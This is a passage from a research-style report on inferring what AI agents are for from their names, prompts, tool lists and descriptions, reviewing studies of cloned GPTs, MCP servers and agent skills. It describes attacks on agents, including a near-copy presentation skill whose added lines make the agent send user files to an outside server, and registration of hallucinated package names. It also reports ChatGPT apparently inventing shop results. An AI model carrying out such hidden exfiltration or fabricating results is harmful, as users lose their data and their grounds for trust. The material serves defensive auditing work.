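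They counted 3,509 squatting apps and 9,575 clones, but many of the shared names are probably coincidences. Among the names of the 1,000 most popular GPTs, "Prompt Engineer" had the most duplicates, appearing 214 times. Anyone who builds a GPT to help with prompts might choose it. When the researchers removed very common names from the list of 1,000, the number of apps with altered versions of names on the list fell from more than 5,000 to 2,871.

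The count of clones, by contrast, probably leaves out many copied prompts. Descriptions are public, and 8,765 apps had one identical to another app's. Instructions are harder to obtain. For the GPT Store, the researchers could compare instructions of at least 50 characters for only 10,358 of 662,294 apps.

Xie and colleagues then inspected a sample of 347 squatting apps by hand and judged 18.7% malicious. Most of these produced sexual, violent or illegal content. Only one app (0.3%) linked to a suspicious website, although the abstract mentions phishing and malware. Among 370 clones, 4.9% broke the stores' rules. A copied name is therefore weak evidence that an agent is dangerous, but copying makes a name a poor guide to who built the agent, particularly when the listing gives no author.

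MCP servers have similar names too. Developers often add "mcp" or "server" to the name of the product that a server connects to, with no agreed format. On npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in such additions. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Li and Gao did not show that any of these packages was malicious, but a user who wants the official one has little information to identify it by. MCP clients can have the same difficulty. According to *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026), they find servers by name and description, without cryptographic proof of identity.

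Identical tool names can make an agent use the wrong tool. Li and Gao connected Cursor, a coding assistant, to two servers that each offered a tool called `send_email`. The model chose the second server's tool, but Cursor ran the first server's because it came earlier in the list. If Order Helper ran on software with this fault, a reader could correctly identify both email tools and still be wrong about which one sends the shop's messages.

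The most deceptive copies keep nearly everything from the original. Liu and colleagues describe a malicious presentation-making skill that was 98.3% identical to a legitimate one. Somebody had added three lines that told the agent to run a "backup" script, which sent the user's files to an outside server. A reader would correctly infer from the name and almost all of the text that the skill makes presentations, but would miss why someone published the copy.

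Other malicious skills in the same study had plain names such as `math-calculator` and `email`. Liu and colleagues conclude that filtering by name has no value for detection, but they support this only with examples. The only statistic they give there concerns file size, which did not correlate with the number of security problems in a skill. To test their conclusion properly, they would need to compare the names of harmful and harmless skills. Their examples do show that a harmless-sounding name is not a good reason to skip a review.

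### When the creator did not write the text

Even an accurate author field may name someone who didn't write the configuration. Stein found that AI coding agents already help to build many MCP servers, and a language model can also draft a system prompt. Suppose Dana had typed "make me an agent that helps customers with their orders", and the platform's assistant had produced a page of instructions covering returns, exchanges and loyalty points. Dana might have skimmed it, seen nothing wrong and clicked "save".

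The metadata would still name Dana as the author. A reader might think she wanted the loyalty points, when the assistant added them because shops often have them. The refunds for late parcels, which she did want, would be missing because she never mentioned them. The longer text would look like better evidence of her intent than the original three-sentence prompt, but she contributed only the request she typed.

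Dana is still the right person to ask, and the shop is still responsible for what it publishes. Under the EU's definition, a use that appears in a published description would probably count as an intended purpose even if an AI system drafted the description and Dana barely read it. But the author field needs more detail to show what she wanted. A platform could record who requested the agent, what they asked for, which parts a model drafted and who approved the result. A reviewer could then see from Dana's original request that the loyalty points were not her idea.

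AI drafting can also introduce contributors whom nobody chose. Language models sometimes refer to nonexistent software packages with plausible names. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes how an attacker can watch for these names and register them, so that a skill installs the attacker's package the next time it runs. The skill's listed author and configuration would stay the same, even though part of its code would now come from the attacker.

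## What happens when the builder's instructions are vague?

If Dana had not used an AI assistant to draft a page of instructions, she might have saved a single line, such as "Help customers with their orders". A reader would have to guess whether the job includes refunds, address changes or complaints.

An instruction is vague if it leaves open several behaviours that are inconsistent with each other. An agent that issues refunds and an agent that refuses them could both be following Dana's line. Vagueness is easy to confuse with ambiguity, generality and absence, which call for different conclusions:

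| Problem | Example | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | "Help customers with their orders." | The agent does order support, but the limits of the job are unknown |
| Ambiguity | "Refund orders delivered late in December." | The agent refunds either December deliveries that were late or all deliveries at the end of the month |
| Generality | "Help staff with any task they bring you." | The builder wanted an agent with a broad job |
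| Absence | An empty instructions field | Nothing, unless other artifacts help |

The instruction "You are a helpful assistant" could be general or vague. The builder may have wanted an assistant for everything, or may have had one job in mind and never described it.

Researchers differ on whether missing information counts as ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) classes "Who was the president?" as ambiguous because the question doesn't specify a year. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats missing information as underspecification, which it keeps separate from ambiguity.

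### How often models guess what the prompt leaves out

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measures what models do when a prompt omits something the builder cares about. It defines underspecification as the omission of essential requirements, which leaves "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors" possible. Its example is a travel adviser's prompt that sets a friendly tone and rules out bookings, but doesn't mention visas or bad weather.

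The researchers chose three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task they compiled 20 plausible requirements from published prompts, a language model's suggestions and mistakes in other models' answers. Each test prompt included ten of the 20, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half the prompts. Scripts and a language model checked the answers against the requirements. In a sample, the model's verdicts matched people's 95.6% of the time.

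Models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often on average when the instructions left it out. But in 41.1% of cases, they still met the missing requirement more than 98% of the time. They guessed format requirements in 70.7% of cases but conditional requirements in only 22.9%. Conditional requirements apply only in certain situations. For example, a model might have to give a warning when the weather could affect a trip.

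Dana's rule about late parcels is conditional too. Conditional rules made up 40% of the full list of requirements but only 14.3% of those from published prompts. The sample of published prompts was small, but it suggests builders tend to leave out the kind of rule that models are worst at guessing.

The guesses were also unstable. The rate at which a model met a requirement varied between prompts more than twice as much when the requirement was unstated. Large drops in performance from one version of a model to the next were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write product descriptions that were easy to skim. So even if an agent behaves as its builder wanted, the behaviour may come from the model's defaults and disappear with the next version.

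Adding every requirement to the prompt didn't solve the problem. Models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one, but GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% with 19 in the same prompt. Yang and colleagues therefore built two tools that use scores on each requirement to improve a prompt, one by rewriting it and the other by choosing which requirements to include. The tools raised accuracy by an average of 4.8 points for Llama 3.3 70B, the only model in this test. Nearly all the gain came from code explanations and product descriptions, while travel advice improved by less than one point.

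The tool that selects requirements also shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%. It dropped 57.9% of the requirements that came from developers' own prompts, and the researchers suggest that models often meet these requirements even when the prompt omits them. Dropping them may help the agent perform better, but it makes the agent's purpose harder to infer because the prompt can contain less of what the builder wanted.

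### Newer models still guess

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones have similar problems. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions for three research agents, which search the web and write long answers with citations. They scored each answer against what the original question asked for. With all the important details removed, average scores fell by between 26% and 65%, depending on the agent and question set.

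One question was about using a drug to control bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question no longer mentioned tonsils, the answer shifted towards patients who were coughing up blood, and its score halved. An agent running on GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 13% to 18% of the questions with all the details removed, and gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing on 55% to 74%.

A model may interpret a vague text the same way every time and still miss what the writer wanted, so asking it several times and comparing the answers can fail to reveal the vagueness. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this method on three coding models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. One task asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. The models kept returning the largest number of any kind, but the task's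 author wanted the largest whole number.

On one set of short Python exercises, models settled on a single wrong interpretation in about 10% of the original tasks and in more than half of some deliberately underspecified versions. So if a model infers the same purpose for an agent five times, the repetition may reflect only the model's tendencies.

### One vague prompt, two lists of tools

A model that can fill gaps in a task can also fill gaps in a description of an agent. If an agent's whole prompt is "You are a helpful assistant", a model asked to summarise its purpose can produce a fluent sentence, but any detail in that sentence has to come from the other artifacts or from the model's own assumptions.

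Suppose two agents have the prompt "You are a helpful assistant for our team. Be professional." The recruitment agent has the tools `search_candidates`, `read_cv` and `schedule_interview`. The office agent has `read_calendar`, `send_email` and `search_files`. A model might summarise them like this:

- **Recruitment agent:** "Helps recruiters shortlist engineering applicants and schedule interviews."
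- **Office agent:** "Helps executives manage meetings, send routine emails and find documents."

Both summaries sound reasonable, but their parts have very different support:

| Agent | Claim | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Works in recruitment | All three tools | Well supported |
| Recruitment | Schedules interviews | `schedule_interview` | The agent can do this, but the prompt doesn't assign it |
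| Recruitment | Shortlists applicants | `read_cv` would help | Assumed |
| Recruitment | Handles engineering jobs | None | Invented |
| Office | Finds documents | `search_files` | The agent can do this, but the prompt doesn't assign it |
| Office | Sends routine emails | `send_email` | The agent can send email, but "routine" is assumed |
| Office | Manages meetings | `read_calendar` | Doubtful, since the tool's name suggests that it can't change the calendar |
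| Office | Works for executives | None | Invented |

The prompt contributes almost nothing to either summary. A more careful summary of the recruitment agent would be: "This agent probably does recruitment work. It can search for candidates, read CVs and schedule interviews. The instructions don't specify its tasks or whether a person must approve them." Even this summary relies on the tools' names and descriptions, which may also be vague or missing.

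Inferring a purpose from the tools also causes a problem for access reviews. Suppose Order Helper's prompt were only "You are a helpful assistant for our shop". Based on `update_billing_record`, a model might write "Helps customers with orders and billing". A reviewer who then compared the tools with this purpose would find that the billing tool fitted, because the purpose was inferred from that tool. With the original prompt about order status, the reviewer would flag the tool. A vaguer prompt can therefore make excessive access harder to find. The reviewer could avoid this by having the model infer the purpose without the tool list, and accepting that the answer will often be "cannot tell".

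### The Tira shopping plugin

A builder who knows exactly what a product does can still describe it too broadly. In 2023, OpenAI let other companies connect their services to ChatGPT through plugins, which it has since replaced. Each plugin had one description for people and another for the model. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) examined a plugin for Tira, an Indian online beauty shop.

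The Tira shopping plugin's description for people mentioned beauty products, but its description for the model offered a search for products in Tira's marketplace without specifying what kind. When the researchers asked for groceries, ChatGPT sent the request to Tira. In another test, they switched on Tira and a second shopping plugin and asked for shoes. ChatGPT presented the same shoes as coming from both shops, but the links to Tira's site didn't work. The researchers thought ChatGPT had probably made up the Tira results.

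Someone who read only the description for the model would have taken Tira for a general shop, because the limit appeared only in the other description. An inventory that stores just one description per agent gives readers no chance to compare the two and correct the mistake. Iqbal and colleagues don't establish why Tira left the limit out, so the case is evidence that the description was broad, not that Tira was trying to attract unrelated requests.

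### Vague descriptions in 138,133 skills

Descriptions of agent skills have similar gaps. In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked 138,133 distinct SKILL.md files from public sources against the official format and common advice.

| Result | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| No description | 1.9% |
| No guidance on when to use the skill | 52.3% |
| A description classed as "non-functional" | 13.5% |
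| At least one defect in the description or its placement | 67.0% |
| At least one defect of any kind | 91.8% |

The larger figures overstate how many purposes are unclear. The description "Creates invoices from order data" makes a skill's purpose clear, but it would count as defective because it omits when to use the skill. The 91.8% also includes cosmetic faults, such as repeating the skill's name as a heading. The 13.5% is probably closer to the share of descriptions that fail to convey a purpose, though it too comes from simple text rules, which the researchers tested on examples they had constructed.

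Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a keyword search of the descriptions could find the right skill. With queries based on the skills' metadata, the right skill came first 88.5% of the time when its description had no defects and 82.6% when it had at least one. The gap is small, so most of the flagged descriptions still contained useful information. Models that choose skills by meaning might do better on both groups of descriptions.

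When a skill's description is vague, a reader can often check the instructions in the body of the file, but an agent with a one-line prompt may have no fuller text to consult.

### Letting the reader answer "cannot tell"

The simplest remedy is to let a model decline to name a purpose, but models often answer when they should abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question gave a dog's dose of medicine per kilogram and asked how much to give her, without stating her weight. Larger models were barely better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the versions without it. A system prompt that encouraged abstention helped but did not solve the problem.

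Smaller reasoning models still had trouble recognising missing information in 2026. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with people on questions that sometimes lacked necessary information. The models abstained less reliably than people did, even though their prompt warned that information might be missing. The people had an advantage because they chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", while the models had to raise the problem themselves. Training that rewarded models for recognising missing information without needless further reasoning improved their abstention by 14.7% on average.

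Models also respond differently to ambiguity depending on whether they are asked to look for it. When Su and Cardie asked models to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the researchers simply asked the questions, no model sought clarification on more than about 5% of them. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar gap in reasoning models, whose internal states can indicate that a problem has no solution even when the models don't tell the user.

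An inventory tool could therefore have a model check first whether the configuration specifies the agent's tasks, and request a summary only if it does. This would flag some clear configurations as vague, since most of the models Su and Cardie tested also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. Giving the models relevant passages made them even less likely to seek clarification. A long tool manifest alongside a one-line prompt might have the same effect, but none of these studies tested models on agents' purposes. Most of the models are also no longer current, and newer ones may abstain more readily.

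### Asking for quotations

A reviewer can also require a quotation from the configuration for every claim in a summary. This would remove "engineering" and "executives" from the summaries above, because nothing in the configuration supports them. Software can check that a quotation appears in the configuration, but a person or another model has to judge whether it supports the claim. In Wen and colleagues' tests, only about 70% of the documents cited by the GPT-5.4 agent supported the claims attached to them.

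That percentage did not change significantly when the researchers removed details from the questions, even though the answers became much less useful. Quotations can limit invention, but a summary of Order Helper could have a perfect quotation for every claim and still omit the late-parcel rule.

A quotation from the tool list also has limited force: `schedule_interview` supports "can schedule interviews" but not "is meant to schedule interviews without approval".

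### Asking the builder

Asking the builder "Is anything missing?" may not reveal a rule they never wrote down. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people often leave out what seems obvious to them. Dana may not think of the late-parcel rule as missing, because everyone on her team knows it.

A model could ask the questions, but it may stop too soon. Huang and colleagues gave models problems with a known number of missing facts. In logic problems missing two facts, the models underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. They also often stopped asking before they had enough information to answer. A fixed list of questions would be safer. It would cover each tool that changes something, the limits on its use and the cases that need a person's approval.

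Richter and Papadakis's results also suggest a weakness in TiCoder, which asks users about differences between versions of a program. If every version rests on the same wrong assumption, TiCoder has no difference to ask about.

Once Dana has answered, the model should write a new summary from all the evidence instead of adding to its old one. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that models averaged about 90% when they received a whole task at once, but 65% when the details arrived over several messages. The models tended to make early assumptions and rely on them too heavily.

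### Reporting a missing purpose

When the builder has left or doesn't reply, the inventory can record the missing purpose itself as a problem, as Silverfort's product does. But there may be too many such problems to investigate. Zhang and colleagues calculated that three simple rules, one of them about descriptions, would flag 85.9% of the skills they collected.

Reviewers could start with agents that have a vague purpose and powerful tools. They should review a vague agent that can rewrite billing records before one that can only search help pages.

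Having a model write the missing descriptions just to clear the list would be a mistake. In a trial by Zhang and colleagues, a model tried to repair 200 defective skills and fixed 58.4% of the detected defects. A model can base a better description of a skill on the instructions in its file, but it would have to invent a purpose for an agent whose only instruction is "You are a helpful assistant". The agent would then pass the check with a description that nobody had confirmed.

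The builder doesn't have to put every answer in the system prompt, where a long list of requirements can make a model less reliable. Dana could add the late-parcel rule to the prompt, because the agent needs it to do its job. Her reasons for attaching each tool could go in the registry, where reviewers can find them.

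## How often do descriptions misstate what the parts of an agent do?

A description can be specific and still be wrong. Suppose the developers of the shop's order system describe `get_order` as a tool that looks up an order, but its code also sends the customer's address to a marketing company. Dana would not know this when she attached the tool. *From Docs to Descriptions* explains that models select tools by their names, descriptions and schemas, without access to the code, so the model that runs Order Helper would not have this information either.

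Anyone who infers an agent's purpose from its tool manifest relies on the tool descriptions in it. Researchers who also have the code can measure how often those descriptions are wrong. They developed the basic methods on phone apps, about ten years before AI agents had tools.

### Phone apps and their descriptions

Android apps must request permission to use sensitive parts of the phone, such as the microphone. In *WHYPER* (2013), Pandita, Xiao and colleagues examined whether an app's store description gives any reason for requesting permission to use the address book, use the calendar or record audio.

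Searching for keywords did not work well. "Contact me at this address" contains the word "contact" but has nothing to do with the address book, while an offer to share yoga exercises with friends by email suggests a need for the address book without using that word. The researchers' software therefore analysed the grammar of each sentence and compared its actions and objects with those in Android's technical documentation. On 581 popular apps, it found 81.5% of the sentences that explained a permission, and 82.8% of the sentences it picked out did explain one.

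The same check on Order Helper would find nothing in the prompt to explain `update_billing_record`. But the method relies on the text being true. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that developers can lie in a description and that their software does not try to detect this.

Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues (2014), in *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions*, went further and compared descriptions with code. Their tool, CHABADA, uses similar apps as a guide to what is normal:

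1. The researchers downloaded popular free apps from Google's store and kept 22,521 with usable English descriptions.
2. An algorithm looked for words that often occur together in the descriptions and formed 30 topics from them. One topic included "map", "track" and "travel".
3. A second algorithm grouped apps with a similar mix of topics into 32 clusters, such as "navigation and travel".
4. The software listed the sensitive Android functions in each app's code, meaning those that require a permission, such as reading the phone's location.
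5. Within each cluster, it learned which sensitive functions were usual and ranked the apps by how far they departed from the pattern.

An app called London Restaurants was in the navigation and travel cluster, where most apps use the phone's location and the internet. It also read the phone number, the device's identifier and the user's accounts, which was unusual for that cluster. The app was sending these details to an advertising service that its description did not mention.

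One of the researchers inspected the five most unusual apps in each cluster, 160 in all. Of these, 42 (26%) secretly acted against their users' interests, and another 20 (13%) did something undisclosed that was not clearly harmful. The other 98 were benign. SoundCloud, for example, stood out because it recorded audio, although its description explained why. Two poker games stood out because, unlike several other apps in their cluster, they did not access sensitive data. CHABADA treats common behaviour as normal even when it is bad, as does the pattern mining that Engler and colleagues used on operating systems.

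The researchers also tested CHABADA on 172 malicious apps, after training it only on apps presumed to be benign. It flagged 56% of the malicious apps and 16% of the benign ones. When the researchers put all the apps in one group instead of clusters, it flagged only 24% of the malware. When they grouped the apps by Google's store categories, it flagged 47%. So an app's description helps identify suspicious behaviour, probably because it shows which other apps to compare the app with.

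The false alarms would still be a problem in a real store. If 100 of 10,000 apps were malicious, the same rates would produce 56 correct alerts and almost 1,600 false ones. The malware samples also had no descriptions. Many were altered copies of real apps, so the researchers used the descriptions of matching apps in the store.

### Custom chatbots in 2024

A custom chatbot has written instructions in place of most of its code, so researchers can compare those instructions with its description. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, collected 786,036 chatbots and similar apps from six stores, including OpenAI's GPT Store. They obtained descriptions for 92% of the apps but instructions for only 7.29%. In the GPT Store, they obtained instructions for only 3.46%.

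The researchers had both the description and the instructions for 42,892 apps. Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, scored the consistency of each pair from 0 (the two covered completely different tasks) to 1 (the instructions precisely extended the description). The researchers counted the 35.31% of apps that scored below 0.6 as inconsistent.

The abstract calls these 15,146 descriptions "misleading", but the model's reasons for the low scores were often milder. Common ones were mismatched details (2,098 apps) and missing information (1,440 apps). A description is meant to be shorter than the instructions, so it will always leave something out. For example, Order Helper's description, "Helps customers with their orders", omits the rule about passing difficult questions to a colleague. A strict scorer might mark it down for this, though the omission would hardly mislead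 anyone.

Some mismatches were clearly deliberate. One app's description called it the most secure AI source, while its instructions contained code for viruses. But the model put relatively few apps in the malicious intent category, which it had not been asked to look for in this comparison.

The 35% figure is best read as an early estimate. It depends on where the researchers set the threshold and on the judgement of a model that was small even by 2024 standards. The sample is also unusual, because 58% of the apps came from FlowGPT, where creators can choose to publish their instructions. The comparison covered less than 2% of the apps collected from the GPT Store.

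Privacy policies were even less complete. GPTs can call outside services through developer-defined tools called Actions. Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, compared the data that each of 4,592 Actions requests with its privacy policy. Only 5.8% of the Actions clearly disclosed all the data they collect, though nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of it. One policy limited collection to names and mailing addresses, but the Action asked for an email address. Here the technical specification was a better guide than the privacy policy, because it has to list the data that the Action needs to run.

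### What counts as an inconsistent tool

The most detailed study of agents' tools is by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. They treat a tool as a pair T = (D, C). D is everything the model can see, including the tool's name and input schema as well as its description, and C is the code. The definition also uses Φ for what a tool does and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, such as changed files or data sent elsewhere:

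DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

Under this definition, a tool is inconsistent if its described functions differ from its actual functions, or if it has an effect that the description does not disclose. Warning of an effect that never happens does not make a tool inconsistent, although listing a function missing from the code does.

Shi and colleagues divide mismatched functions into four subtypes and undisclosed effects into three. They illustrate all seven with a tool that searches for files:

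| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Searches cloud storage as well |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches files by name |
| Heavy use of resources | "Search local files by name" | Builds an index of the whole disk first |
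| Changed state | "Search local files by name" | Opens the folder to every user of the computer, then searches |
| Leaked data | "Search local files by name" | Searches, and uploads the query to another server |

The study includes ambiguous descriptions, so it counts some vague descriptions together with wrong ones. For example, saying that a file-search tool processes files is vague but not false, because searching is a loose form of processing.

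A consistent tool can still be dangerous. If the code behind Order Helper's `update_billing_record` does what the tool's broad schema allows, the tool is consistent under this definition, or at worst ambiguous, so the check would not help a reviewer decide whether a support agent should have the tool.

### Asking the question both ways

Shi and colleagues built a tool called DCIChecker, which works without running any code:

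1. It finds each tool in a server's source code and extracts the name, schema and description.
2. It collects the tool's main function and the project's own functions that this one calls, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests, with details like the web address where possible.
3. A "direct" prompt asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description is consistent with the code.
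4. A "reverse" prompt asks the model whether the two are inconsistent. Both prompts include the seven subtypes, and the model must choose one if it finds a problem.
5. If the two answers match, including the subtype, DCIChecker accepts them. If not, an "arbitration" prompt gives the model both explanations and asks for a final decision.

For the `get_order` tool that sends addresses to a marketing company, the model might answer "consistent" to the direct prompt, because the code does look up an order. The reverse prompt would direct the model's attention to anything the description leaves out, so the model would probably report leaked data. In the arbitration step, the model would decide whether the leak was real and important.

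The wording of the question made a large difference on 400 real tools that people had also labelled:

| Prompts used | Flagged tools that were inconsistent | Inconsistent tools flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Reverse only | 78.8% | 100% |
| All three | 96.0% | 97.5% |

A reviewer who asks a model whether a description matches the code may therefore miss about half of the problems. Asking the model only to find problems produces more false alarms. Because the answers to these two questions often differed, 153 of the 400 tools needed arbitration.

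In a separate test, the researchers took 280 pairs of code and accurate descriptions and used a language model to introduce an inconsistency into each pair, 40 for each of seven subtypes. DCIChecker caught 263. It caught at least 38 of 40 for six subtypes, but only 26 of 40 for ambiguous descriptions. This fits the evidence that models often fail to notice vagueness in a request. Existing security scanners did much worse because they look for other kinds of problem. Agent Scan, which checks agents and their tools, flagged 69 of the 280, and Semgrep, which searches code for unsafe patterns, flagged 12.

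### One described tool in nine

The researchers then ran DCIChecker on 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. These had 19,200 tools, of which 17,030 had both a description and code to compare. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 as inconsistent, or 11.2% of the tools it could check. This figure is more useful than the 9.93% in the abstract, which is a share of all the tools.

Another 2,170 tools (11.3%) had no description. Shi and colleagues suggest that some developers don't know where descriptions come from. If a developer doesn't supply one, the standard Python software for MCP can use the comment at the top of the function. A developer who omits both may unknowingly publish a tool without a description.

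Overclaimed functions were the most common problem, at 35.4% of the inconsistent tools. The four subtypes of mismatched function together made up 75.2%, and undisclosed effects the other 24.8%. Some of the individual cases are alarming:

- The description of a trading tool mentioned a step in which the user must approve each order, but the code submitted orders immediately.
- A tool described as a local PDF converter uploaded the document to an outside service.
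- A tool that was only supposed to repeat a message added a secret key to its reply.
- A weather tool fetched exchange rates.

At least one inconsistent tool appeared on 775 servers (35%), and 183 of those servers had 60% of all the inconsistent tools. On servers with several inconsistent tools, about two-thirds of those tools had the server's most common subtype of inconsistency. Shi and colleagues think shared templates and habits may explain this. A reviewer who finds one wrong description should therefore check the server's other tools for the same mistake.

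The study does not establish how many of these mismatches were deliberate. Some descriptions may once have been accurate, and others may describe features that the developers planned but never built.

DCIChecker also does not follow calls into most outside libraries, and it cannot examine a service at the other end of a network request. If `get_order` passed an address to a delivery company's system, the code would show the transfer but not what the company did with the address. The results may not hold for servers written in languages other than Python, which accounts for only about 40% of working MCP servers.

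### How many inconsistent tools did DCIChecker miss?

The 97.5% in the last row of the prompt table is DCIChecker's reported recall, the share of inconsistent tools that it flags. This is too high as an estimate for the full collection because the researchers drew half of the 400 tools from those DCIChecker had flagged and half from those it had passed, whereas in the full collection it passed eight times as many as it flagged. Each flagged tool in the sample therefore represents about ten tools in the full collection, and each unflagged one about 76.

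Two of the researchers checked each tool in the sample, and a third settled any disagreements. They found eight false alarms and five misses. If they drew each half of the sample at random, the results can be scaled up as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in the collection | 1,907 | 15,123 |
| Tools in the sample | 200 | 200 |
| Inconsistent tools in the sample | 192 (96%) | 5 (2.5%) |
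| Estimated inconsistent tools in the collection | 1,831 | 378 |

The reported recall is 192 / (192 + 5) = 97.5%. With the scaled-up numbers, it is 1,831 / (1,831 + 378), or about 83%. Shi and colleagues do not make this adjustment, but it uses only their figures.

Five misses are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged tools that are inconsistent runs from about 1.1% to 5.7%, which would mean 160 to 865 missed tools and a recall of 92% to 68%. This uncertainty does not affect the 96% precision, which depends only on flagged tools.

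DCIChecker is still a good detector at 83%, but the adjustment would raise the estimated share of described tools that are inconsistent from 11% to 13%, or about 2,200 tools. A tool that DCIChecker passed is also not necessarily safe, because on these figures about one in 40 of the tools it passed has a description that does not match its code.

### Whole servers and whole skills

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, studied 10,240 MCP servers. Their software, MCPDiff, uses a language model to list the functions in each server's code and those described in its README and manifest files. It then measures what share of the code's functions these files cover.

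| Share of the code's functions covered | Servers |
|---|---|
| All | 5,303 (52%) |
| 80% to 100% | 3,544 (35%) |
| 40% to 80% | 1,079 (11%) |
| Less than 40% | 314 (3%) |

Li and colleagues treat the last two groups, almost 14% of the servers, as having substantial mismatches. They ignore functions that appear in the files but not in the code, because such functions cannot do harm. This is reasonable for a security team looking for hidden behaviour, but it excludes the most common problem Shi and colleagues found. When they rebuilt MCPDiff from its published description, their version caught only 11 of the 40 overclaimed functions in their test.

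One of the servers connects agents to a stockbroker, but its documentation left out the functions for placing and cancelling orders, so a reader would not learn from it that an agent could trade. A function missing from a README may still appear in the tool manifest that the agent receives, so the omission could mislead a human reader without misleading the model. Li and colleagues don't report comparing MCPDiff's ratings with human judgements, so the 14% is less certain than the rate for tools.

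Popularity was not a reliable sign of accurate documentation. The share of servers with full coverage fell from 53% among those with fewer than ten GitHub stars (a measure of popularity) to 29% among those with 1,000 to 9,999, although very low coverage was rare among popular servers. This may be because popular projects grow and their READMEs mention only the main features. The share of servers with substantial mismatches also varied by marketplace, from 22% on MCP Market to 14% on Smithery and 11% on MCP World.

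In *SkillConsist* (2026), Meng, Zheng and colleagues collected the 500 most-downloaded agent skills from the ClawHub marketplace and 133 from a set of test packages, many of them malicious. Two people independently compared what each skill offers with what it does, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well (kappa of 0.76). Of the 500 ClawHub skills, 259 (52%) were inconsistent.

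Across both sources, the reviewers recorded 442 separate inconsistencies:

| Type | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Unimplemented | The skill offers something that it does not do | 218 |
| Conflict | The skill does it differently from the description | 183 |
| Undeclared | The skill does something that it does not mention | 41 |

A conflict can be minor. In one illustration, the documentation states one default file format for exports and the code uses another. This mistake could break someone's work but would not change anyone's idea of what the skill is for.

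The rates for tools, servers and skills differ partly because the studies count different things. Suppose the shop's order system has a server with ten tools. Nine of the descriptions are accurate, and the tenth mentions delivery forecasts that the code does not produce. Shi and colleagues would count one inconsistent tool out of ten, and one affected server. Li and colleagues would give the server a perfect score, because the descriptions cover everything the code does. If the same tools were packaged as a skill, Meng and colleagues would count the whole skill as inconsistent.

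Longer documentation also has more statements that could be wrong. If each statement about a skill independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, 54% of skills with 15 statements would have at least one mistake. A rate of 52% is therefore consistent with most statements being accurate.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

Skills are harder to check automatically than tools because their files mix descriptions with instructions that the agent will follow. An example command may show an option, and the next sentence may tell the agent to run a script and upload the result. Meng and colleagues' software, also called SkillConsist, first has a language model separate what a skill offers from what it does. It then links related steps on each side and looks for matches in both directions, so one line of description can correspond to several steps in the code.

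The researchers compared it with the same model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, working alone from the skill's files. These are the results for the ClawHub skills:

| Measure | Model alone | SkillConsist |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged skills that were inconsistent | 72% | 87% |
| Inconsistent skills flagged | 66% | 87% |
| Reported inconsistencies that were real | 12% | 66% |
| Known inconsistencies found | 14% | 56% |

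The model alone was right about most of the skills it flagged, but few of the specific problems it reported were real, so it must often have flagged a skill for the wrong reason. A developer who received its report would waste time on problems that don't exist and might not fix the real one. Even SkillConsist missed 44% of the known inconsistencies, so a reviewer should treat its reports as a starting point.

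SkillConsist's findings can also help identify malicious skills, though only to a limited extent. Of the 133 test packages, 84 were malicious, and an existing scanner found half of them. Adding SkillConsist's medium- and high-risk findings raised the share found to 63%, with few false alarms. But the reviewers judged only 60 of the 133 packages inconsistent with their descriptions, so at least 24 of the malicious ones matched theirs.

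### What a wrong description does to an inferred purpose

Whether a wrong description leads a reader to infer the wrong purpose depends on what the reader means by "purpose". Suppose the description of `search_help_pages` mentions the returns policy, but the code never searches it. Dana read the description and attached the tool so that Order Helper could answer questions about returns. The incorrect description is better evidence of what she intended than the code is. But a reader who wants to know what Order Helper can access would be misled by the description and would learn more from the code.

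When a description claims a function that the tool's code lacks, the claim can also be a clue to what the developer wanted. Shi and colleagues suggest that many of these descriptions list capabilities that developers intended or hoped to add. Such a description shows the developer's plan rather than what the tool does today, like the comment that gave the correct limit for the discount function.

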